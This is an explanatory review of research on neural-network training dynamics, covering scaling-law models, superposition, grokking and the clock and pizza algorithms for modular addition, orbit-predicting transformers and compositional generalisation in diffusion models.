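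Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset built to satisfy its assumptions. It contained 500 parity problems, each on a different set of three bits out of 100. Extra bits indicated which problem to solve, and the problems' frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as predicted. Larger networks solved more problems, approximately in order of frequency.

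The evidence from language models is much weaker. On about 10 million tokens of text, the loss of the six smallest Pythia models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest didn't fit. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that an underlying smooth process could be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since there was only one training run per size.

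To look for the quanta themselves, they also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, assuming that these used the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If group sizes reflect how often the model uses each quantum, they should fall with rank along a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the prediction, but the test was not demanding, because the result is consistent with any α from 0.04 to 0.44.

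### Skills learned one after another

The quantization model also predicts how long training should take. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, a skill that is ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a small network on two unrelated parity problems, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer problem took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after learning the more frequent one. They call this the Domino effect.

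To explain it, they built three models, each simpler than the last. In the Geometry model, each skill corresponds to a direction in weight space, and the skill level is how far the weights have moved in that direction. The total loss is the sum of the losses on each skill, weighted by the skill's frequency. The model assumes that skills are independent and that each depends linearly on the weights.

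In this model, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) determines whether the Domino effect appears. Plain gradient descent adds the gradients of the two skills, so each skill progresses at its own pace and the rare one takes longer in proportion to its rarity. SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. If the frequent skill contributes +0.9 or −0.9 to the gradient of each weight and the rare skill +0.1 or −0.1, the frequent skill determines every sign, and the weights move as if the rare skill didn't exist. Once the network has nearly mastered the frequent skill, that skill's gradient fades and the rare skill determines the signs. In simulations with SignGD, the second skill took about twice as long as the first, however rare it was. Adam's behaviour fell between that of gradient descent and SignGD.

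The Resource model keeps only the skill levels. If *u*ᵢ is the unlearned part of skill *i*, starting at 1, and *p*ᵢ is its frequency, then

d*u*ᵢ/dt = −*r* · *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / (Σ *p*ⱼ*u*ⱼ + N₀)

where *r* is an effective learning rate, the sum runs over all skills, and N₀ stands for effort wasted on noise. Ziming Liu and colleagues chose N₀ to match the Geometry model, so close agreement between the two is partly a matter of fitting. But the same value kept working when they changed the number of skills or their frequencies.

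The equation implies that *u*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ) is the same for every skill at any moment. If two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the network has learned 23% of the second skill when it has learned 90% of the first. If the frequencies are 0.95 and 0.05, it has learned only 11% of the second skill at that point. In the limit of very unequal frequencies and no waste, the Resource model becomes the Domino model, in which the network learns one skill at a time and every skill takes equally long.

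This changes the scaling law for training time. In the Domino model, the number of skills a network has learned is proportional to the number of training steps S, so the loss falls as S^(−α), faster than the S^(−α/(1+α)) predicted by the quantization model. The researchers repeated the experiment with 500 parity problems, using several settings of Adam. With the best settings, the measured exponents mostly lay between the two predictions. The exponents also varied with the setting, an effect the original analysis had ignored. Michaud and Ziming Liu worked on both papers, so this was not an independent test.

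Both models fail if skill frequencies are as unequal as word frequencies in natural text, where the *k*th most common word has a frequency of roughly 1/*k*. In that case α = 0, and a larger network would bring no power-law improvement. The Geometry model does better: with 1,000 skills and fewer dimensions than skills, the directions have to overlap, and the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data, found about the same value. However, the match is for a single number and depends on assuming that skills follow the same frequencies as words.

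A Domino effect can have causes other than unequal frequency. In another experiment, a network had to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to learn the third only after it had mastered the first two. The researchers then replaced the third problem with the parity of four other bits, which was just as hard but couldn't be computed from the first two answers. The network learned this problem much later, so it must have used the simpler parities to learn the original one.

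The Resource model can imitate the original result if the third skill's learning rate depends on the first two. To match the curve for the replacement problem, the researchers had to raise the third skill's frequency by hand from 0.0045 to 0.08 after 2,000 steps, so the model describes that case more than it explains it.

They also tested some of the model's practical implications. If rare skills are learned later, giving them more weight early should speed up training. The researchers pretrained GPT-2 Small for 10,000 steps, giving extra weight to tokens with a high loss. Doing this for the first 2,000 steps helped most, and continuing longer reduced the benefit or slowed training. They suspect the reason is that some tokens have a high loss because they are unpredictable, not because GPT-2 lacks a rare skill.

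### Superposition

The overlapping directions in the Geometry model are an example of the more general problem of how a network represents more things than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for features, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is about music". A network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. In a space of *m* dimensions, at most *m* directions can be at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly at right angles. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions holds them in superposition. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is a major obstacle to interpreting networks.

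In the toy model, the input is a list of *n* feature values. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers and then tries to restore it:

*h* = W*x*

output = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the compressed version, Wᵀ is the same weight matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants.

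The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature and ignore the second, or store both in opposite directions, with weights +1 and −1. Suppose it stores both and the input is (0.7, 0). Then *h* is 0.7, and the outputs before the ReLU are 0.7 and −0.7. The ReLU turns −0.7 into 0, so the network restores the input perfectly. But if the input is (0.7, 0.5), *h* is 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), which is far from the input.

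The better choice depends on how often both features are active. If each is active with probability *q* and both matter equally, the average squared error is

ignoring one feature: *q*/3 − *q*²/4

opposite directions: *q*²/3

The two are equal at *q* = 4/7, or about 0.57. Opposite directions are four times worse when features are always active, but about nine times better when each feature is active a tenth of the time. The best solution therefore switches abruptly at this threshold, much as a material changes phase. Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of the second feature, trained ten networks at each setting, and found sharp boundaries like the calculated ones.

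Larger versions of the model arranged features in regular shapes. With five features in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when all features were always active. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry might be peculiar to their toy model, and wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks." By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying the idea to models with billions of weights, extracting features with sparse autoencoders, a method for separating overlapping features. Theorists are still studying the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and distinguishes partial superposition, in which the network still leaves out some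 features, from full representation.

### Superposition and scaling laws

A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that this shortage of dimensions is an important reason why larger models have lower loss. They used a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others, and varied its width *m*, the number of dimensions.

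They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a term in the update rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Under strong decay, only about *m* features kept weights well above zero in length, which is weak superposition. When they reversed the term so that it pushed each feature's weights towards a length of 1, the network represented all the features, which is strong superposition.

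Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. If feature frequencies fall as 1/*k*^(1+α), the loss falls as *m*^(−α), for the same reason as in the quantization model. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

Under strong superposition the network leaves nothing out, and the loss comes from overlaps. The squares of the coordinates of a random vector of length 1 in *m* dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/*m*. The overlap between two such vectors is the coordinate of one along the other, so its square also averages 1/*m*. The error is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves the loss. In the experiments this held for a wide range of frequencies. If α exceeded about 0.5, the loss fell faster, approximately as *m*^(−2α). Yizhou Liu and colleagues can explain both extremes but found the rule connecting them by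 observation, and they say they haven't rigorously solved the model.

They then checked four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and examined the final matrix, which converts the model's internal activity into scores for the tokens. The squared overlaps between its rows shrank roughly as 1/*m*. They also fitted the loss with the formula

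loss = C/*m*^β + constant

where the constant covers everything that doesn't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language. The exponent β came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models. Token frequencies in text are close to α = 0, for which weak superposition predicts an exponent near 0 and strong superposition predicts 1.

The data clearly favour strong superposition over the other regime, although 0.91 is somewhat below 1. The overlaps are less informative than they look, because random vectors would also have squared overlaps of 1/*m*. The fit to the loss has a more serious problem. Wider models also have more layers, so the extra depth could be lowering the loss. Yizhou Liu and colleagues recognise this and expect the part of the loss that depends on depth to shrink at a similar rate, but they don't have a theory of it. They say developers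 have mostly added depth beyond 70 billion weights, so the scaling law may change there.

The exponent also depends on how researchers fit the curve. A width exponent of 0.91 corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.36 in the number of weights, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083, also on Pythia models. Much of the gap probably arises because 0.083 describes the fall of the whole loss, including the constant, while 0.36 describes only the part that depends on size.

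### One curve, several possible causes

A solvable model can prove that one cause is sufficient for an effect, which refutes claims that some other cause is necessary. Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, can learn in stages, so a sudden jump alone does not prove that a network has discovered a new algorithm. Michaud and colleagues showed that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth scaling law.

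Several different causes can each produce the same learning curve. A plateau followed by a jump could come from small starting weights, a more frequent skill that dominates the updates, a prerequisite the network hasn't learned yet, or attention to the wrong tokens. Power laws appear in the quantization model, in strong superposition and in regression. A good fit to a large model's loss curve is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

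The explanations imply different results when an experimenter intervenes. Smaller starting weights should lengthen the plateau in a deep linear network. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent should greatly delay a rare skill if the Domino effect is responsible. Removing the simpler problems should delay a skill that builds on them. For superposition, the natural experiment is to vary width and depth separately. Most of these tests require repeating the training from the start, which takes little compute for a toy model but a great deal for a large language model. Without them, a solvable model offers only a candidate explanation of what happens in the large one.

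## Small trained networks taken apart

Researchers can rarely infer the mechanism behind a learning curve from the curve alone, so some work out what a trained network's weights compute. The work is slow, and the most complete results come from small networks trained on simple tasks. The best-studied task is modular addition, which is addition in which the count returns to zero when it reaches some number *p*. On a clock, *p* = 12, so 7 + 9 = 4.

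### The discovery of grokking

Interest in the task grew out of an odd result in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained small transformers to fill in tables, like multiplication tables, for a dozen mathematical operations. The researchers trained each network on a random part of a table and tested it on the rest. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not indicate that 8 comes after 7.

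In the most striking run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly all of its training examples correctly. On the other half, it did little better than guessing for about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this grokking. It surprised people because a network that has memorised its examples usually improves only slightly with further training.

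The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a task that required combining two reorderings of five objects, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply that time by five to eight. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training examples and on the rest of the table rose almost together.

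Of the changes that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most. It more than halved the data a network needed compared with most of the other changes. They also plotted the weights of some networks that had generalised, and in the plot for modular addition, the numbers lay in a circle.

### Adding numbers by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

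The network adds numbers by turning them into angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 9 is at 270°. Their sum is 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock.

A network can't add angles directly, because it represents each number by the coordinates of its point on the circle, the cosine and sine of the angle. For 7 these are (−0.87, −0.5), and for 9 they are (0, −1). The network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

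cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 7 and 9, the first gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the second gives 0 + 0.87 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the point at 120°. The correct answer, 4, scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, opposite 4 on the clock, scores −1.

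With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency, *k*, and the next number is *k* places further round instead of one. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 52, neighbouring numbers are 166° apart, so an answer that is off by one scores −0.97. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and an answer that is off by one totals about −2.

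Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the weights that turn numbers into vectors, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

A network may not depend on a pattern found in its weights, so the researchers used ablations, which remove part of the network's computation and measure the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the already tiny loss by 70%. In another test, they removed the ten directions of internal activity that carry the cosines and sines. The loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers.

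They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the small network that follows attention with formulas built from sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about how a network works, because the formulas could replace much of the network. The formulas fit the other 79 units less well, so the description isn't quite complete.

### Gradual change before the jump

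Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track it through training with two new measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the output, so it shows how well the rotation method works by itself. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training examples, which shows how much the network still relies on memorisation.

The measures divided training into three phases:

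- Memorisation, up to pass 1,400. The loss on the training examples fell, and so did the excluded loss. The network wasn't yet using the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400. Accuracy seemed stuck, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with rotation.
- Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and only then did the network suddenly do well on new pairs.

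So most of the circuit was in place before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The leftover memorisation had been causing wrong answers on those pairs, and accuracy rose when it disappeared.

Both measures require the key frequencies, which the researchers could identify only after training had finished. Researchers can therefore use the measures to explain a jump afterwards, but not to predict one in a network that nobody has yet analyzed. Nanda and colleagues say that they can't predict when a jump will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks trained on this task.

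### Why generalisation takes so long

The circuit explains how the network adds, but not what sets the length of the delay. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Towards Understanding Grokking* using an effective theory, the physicists' term for a description that leaves out the underlying details. Their theory ignores almost everything except the positions of the vectors that represent the numbers.

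The toy network does ordinary addition with the numbers 0 to 9. It represents each number as a vector, adds the two vectors, and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 = 14, and the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8. The decoder then receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8 and answers 14, even if 5 + 9 was not in the training data. Four vectors related in this way form a parallelogram. If the vectors for all ten numbers are evenly spaced along a line, every possible parallelogram is present and the network can get every sum right.

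Two training examples with the same answer push the vectors towards such a parallelogram, because the decoder has to give the same output for both. The theory treats each such pair as an equation that the vectors must satisfy. With enough examples, only an evenly spaced line satisfies them all. Liu and colleagues calculated that this becomes likely when the training data includes around 40% of the 55 possible sums, and real networks began to form this line at about the same point. The theory also correctly predicted that more data would shorten the delay, although the predicted times were only roughly right.

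They then varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and sorted the results into four "phases", according to whether a network reached 90% accuracy within 100,000 steps:

| Phase | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes, less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | yes | yes, but after a longer delay |
| Memorisation | yes | no |
| Confusion | no | no |

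Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation on a map of the settings, and Liu and colleagues concluded that it is probably a sign of badly chosen settings. In a transformer that added modulo 53, strong dropout, which switches off random units during training, eliminated the delay in generalising. These phases are less strictly defined than those of a magnet, because changing the 1,000-step cutoff would move the border between comprehension and grokking.

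A second theory concerns the overall size of the weights, measured by the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) held the norm at various values and trained the network as well as they could at each. The training loss was low at any norm above a certain size, but the loss on new examples was low only near one value.

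A network whose norm is too large can therefore memorise its examples quickly and then get stuck, because the training loss is almost zero and no longer moves the weights. Only weight decay still acts on them. If the norm starts at *w*₀ and has to shrink to *w*꜀, the number of steps is

t = ln(*w*₀/*w*꜀) / (ηγ)

where η is the learning rate and γ the strength of weight decay. With η = 0.001 and γ = 1, halving the norm takes about 690 steps. With γ = 0.1 it takes about 6,900. The delay should be inversely proportional to weight decay.

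This prediction held for a transformer learning modular addition over a roughly hundredfold range of weight decay. It held over a narrower range for a network that classified handwritten digits, which generalised sooner than predicted when weight decay was very low. The researchers had induced grokking in that network by cutting its training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying its starting weights by nine. They also produced weaker versions of grokking with film reviews and molecules. When they kept the norm of the modular-addition transformer's weights at 0.8 times its usual starting value, the delay before it generalised almost disappeared.

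These interventions show that the size of the weights matters, but shrinking alone can't explain the whole delay. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, the formula gives a delay of 10,000 steps only if the norm falls by a factor of about 22,000, which is implausible. *Omnigrok* adds a second stage for tasks like addition. Once the norm has shrunk far enough, the training loss starts to counteract further shrinking, and the network moves slowly towards a better arrangement of its number vectors. The total time is still inversely proportional to weight decay.

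The target norm is also not fixed. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks with the same design, optimiser, task size and weight decay grok at nearly the same norm, but that this norm was about 49 when weight decay was 3 and about 63 when it was 0.3. The norm also grew with *p*. The critical norm may partly be the level at which weight decay and the training loss balance, rather than a threshold set by the task.

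Another theory also predicts the inverse relationship, so the relationship does not settle which theory is right. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) starts from the fact that networks can use many different frequencies for modular addition. Weight decay favours spreading the work among them because it penalises the sum of squares, which is 1 if one frequency does all the work with strength 1, but 0.5 if two equally useful frequencies do half each. From this Schiffman derives a delay that shrinks as weight decay or the number of available frequencies increases. In experiments with twelve seeds per setting, the delay was proportional to weight decay to the power −0.95, close to the predicted −1. It also shrank as *p* grew, and networks with *p* of 17 or less did not generalise within 50,000 steps.

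Grokking doesn't always require weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, meaning methods that discourage memorisation. But Power and colleagues' most dramatic run used no weight decay. It trained on small random batches instead of the full training set at once, and the resulting noise may have had a similar effect.

Some researchers look for a more general cause. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, so it doesn't require a neural network, let alone a circuit like Nanda and colleagues'. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) argues that the central event is a change in the network's complexity, and that signs such as the weight norm are more specific to particular cases. *Grokking as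 a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) compares grokking to transitions like boiling, in which a system jumps from one distinct state to another. In most of these accounts, a network can fit its training data in at least two ways, and the one that generalises takes longer to reach. The accounts differ on why it takes longer and what finally causes the network to switch to it.

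### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks learn a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues found. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard one used rotation, which they call the clock algorithm. In another, they fixed the attention so that it treated both numbers equally, and this network used what they named the pizza algorithm.

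The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 9 add up to 4, and their midpoint is at 240°. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint is at 60°, exactly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through the centre that joins these two directions. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

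The pizza algorithm suits a network without adjustable attention because it needs only absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute each one, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The clock algorithm has to multiply one input by another, which attention can do.

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 2. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another. It got 33% of sums right with one circle, 91% with three, and 100% with all six.

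The same weakness shows which algorithm a network uses. Unlike a clock network, a pizza network should be less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%.

They then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and normal. Those with weak attention mostly used the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly used the clock. The changeover was fairly sharp and came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. All these networks added perfectly, so nobody could have detected the change from their answers.

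The clock and pizza algorithms together describe only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. By their strict standard, the numbers formed circles in 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In some others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms those networks use for later work.

### How much do different networks have in common?

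In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for common solutions across a family of related tasks. They used seven groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two operations, the network must name the single operation that has the same effect as doing both in order.

Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements they represent. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them gives Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this general method in all seven groups and in two network designs.

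But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks to combine reorderings of five objects, changing only the random seed. Most networks learned two sets and some learned more, but they didn't all learn the same ones. They usually first learned a simple set that records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. After that, they had no consistent tendency to learn simpler sets. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a general method but not the specific features and circuits.

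Schiffman (2026) looked for what such networks share and found a similar result for modular addition. Schiffman searched a layer's activity for a "core", a small set of directions that is enough to perform the task and without which the network fails. In three transformers that added modulo 53, a core formed at the moment of grokking. Schiffman then fitted a matrix to how the core's activity changed when an input increased by one, without assuming that circles would be involved. The matrix was a combination of rotations in all three networks, but the frequencies differed.

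The core also kept changing after the network had mastered the task. When training continued for 20,000 passes with weight decay, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the core stayed small. The circuit a researcher finds therefore depends on when training stopped, even if the network's answers haven't changed.

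Schiffman's other small experiment is less convincing. Three transformers learned to predict a random process with four states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their weights were quite different, but each had a three-dimensional core whose activity changed over time in a way that matched the true process. However, activity that merely recorded the current state in four independent directions would produce the same match. The result shows that the networks kept the information they needed, but they may have used it in different ways.

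### Orbits without Newton's law

In modular addition, a network can't do well on new pairs without finding some structure in the task. With planetary orbits, good predictions require less. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to both masses and to one over the square of the distance:

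F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned this law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of planet positions. In new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

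They then fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the force on each planet. If it already represented the quantities in Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for formulas, to find one that fit its predictions. The search gave a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass but not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

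That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A light planet's path barely depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The only clue to the mass is the Sun's slight movement. The transformer received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the Earth-Sun distance, and even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. The transformer may therefore have had no way to infer many of the masses that the comparison model received directly. This matters less in our own solar system, where the same few planets appear throughout.

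Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on force alone. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks, each based on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state. They found something comparable in networks trained on the board game Othello. When a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board got it wrong, the wrong board often still had the same legal moves as the real one. Both results suggest that the networks had learned the distinctions they needed for prediction and not much more.

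Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, use the orbit study to warn neuroscientists that a model can predict brain activity well without revealing how the brain works. They compare such a model to Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which accurately predicted the positions of the planets from a false theory.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating every bin as a separate token. The network therefore had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only approximately, which made distances, and hence forces, hard to compute. In a simpler task with waves instead of orbits, doubling the number of bins meant the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map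 of the bins.

Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up as the network predicted one position after another, so they added noise to the training inputs to make it less sensitive to such errors. With these two changes the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces, as in Newton's account. The network can predict from a long stretch of an orbit by continuing the curve, but with only the last few positions it has to compute how the planet's motion is changing.

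Their orbits were simpler than Vafa and colleagues', with one planet, a fixed sun and the same strength of gravity throughout, so the planet's mass did not matter. The short attention window was also a substantial hint. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions determine the next one if the time steps are short, and the researchers chose the window because they already knew this. Someone studying data with an unknown law would not know which window to choose.

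## Experiments that vary the concepts in the training data

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network had learned the quantities behind its data by training it further on new tasks. Hidenori Tanaka's group at NTT Research tests this more directly, by building images or sentences from a few independent concepts, such as shape, colour and size, and leaving some combinations out of the training data. A network that has learned the concepts separately should be able to produce the missing combinations, while one that has only memorised its examples should fail.

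### Drawing unseen combinations

Most of this work uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a description of what to draw.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on pictures of single objects that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. The training data contained four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one respect (a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle). They described each picture with three numbers, each 0 or 1, instead of text, which ruled out failures caused by a separate network misreading the words. To score the generated images,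 they trained a classifier for each concept (shape, color and size) and multiplied the probabilities that the three classifiers gave to the requested values.

Three of the withheld combinations differ from the nearest training example in one concept, and the fourth, a small blue triangle, differs in two. The network learned the three closer combinations first. It got shapes and sizes roughly right by about the 4th pass through the training data, but until about the 10th it drew almost everything in red, the colour of three of the four training combinations. It learned to draw the blue objects that differ in one concept around the 20th pass, and the small blue triangle around the 40th. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth concept, the network again learned combinations closer to the training data first.

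The results also depended on which combinations the network was trained on. In another experiment, the only small object in the training data was a blue triangle, and the network drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases the network forgot combinations it had already learned.

### Why combined abilities appear suddenly

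Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden success with the small blue triangle by multiplication. The network has to get the shape, the colour and the size right in the same picture. If it gets each right half the time, and the errors are independent, it succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If it gets each right 90% of the time, the probability is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

Each skill has become less than twice as reliable, but the combination succeeds almost six times as often.

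Okawa and colleagues also worked out how this would look over time. Suppose a task needs *n* basic skills, and at each training step the network has a probability *p* of acquiring any skill it still lacks. The probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With *p* = 0.01, the network has a 50% chance of having one particular skill after about 69 steps, three particular skills after 157, ten after 269 and a hundred after 495. The time grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so a network that keeps acquiring basic skills should gain many combinations within a short period.

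Schaeffer and colleagues used nearly the same arithmetic to attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Okawa and colleagues instead consider the smooth average misleading, because a small red triangle is the wrong picture if someone wanted a blue one. The product is the better measure of whether a network can do the task, but a jump in the product doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the network.

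Multiplication also explains only part of the result. Colour stayed weak until the last stage of training. If the other two factors are already close to 1, the product follows colour, so the jump mostly reflects a late improvement in colour, and the formula doesn't explain why colour improved last.

Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training images showing a single combination of concepts from 0 to 300. About ten large blue circles were enough for the network to start learning to change colour, but it needed considerably more large red triangles before it could change shape. They suggest that developers who want to keep a harmful ability out of a model may not have to remove every relevant example, as long as few enough remain. Their suggestion assumes that a model lacks an ability if ordinary prompts don't produce it, which the group's next paper gave reason to doubt.

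### Concept space and hidden capabilities

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) tracks training in a "concept space" with one axis for each independent concept. For example, when the network is asked for a small blue circle, its coordinates at any point in training are the share of its images that are blue and the share that are small. Over training, these coordinates trace a path that should end at (1, 1).

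They also defined concept signal, which is how much an image changes when one concept changes and the others stay the same:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

Here *z* is the list of concept values and G is the process that turns them into an image. The researchers increased the colour signal by making the red and blue less similar, and the size signal by making the large and small circles differ more in size.

The training data were large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each. The stronger a concept's signal, the sooner the network learned to apply that concept to the withheld small blue circle. The signals also affected the path. When size had the stronger signal, the network at first generated small red circles, which were in the training data, when prompted for small blue ones. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation. Later the path turned sharply towards (1, 1).

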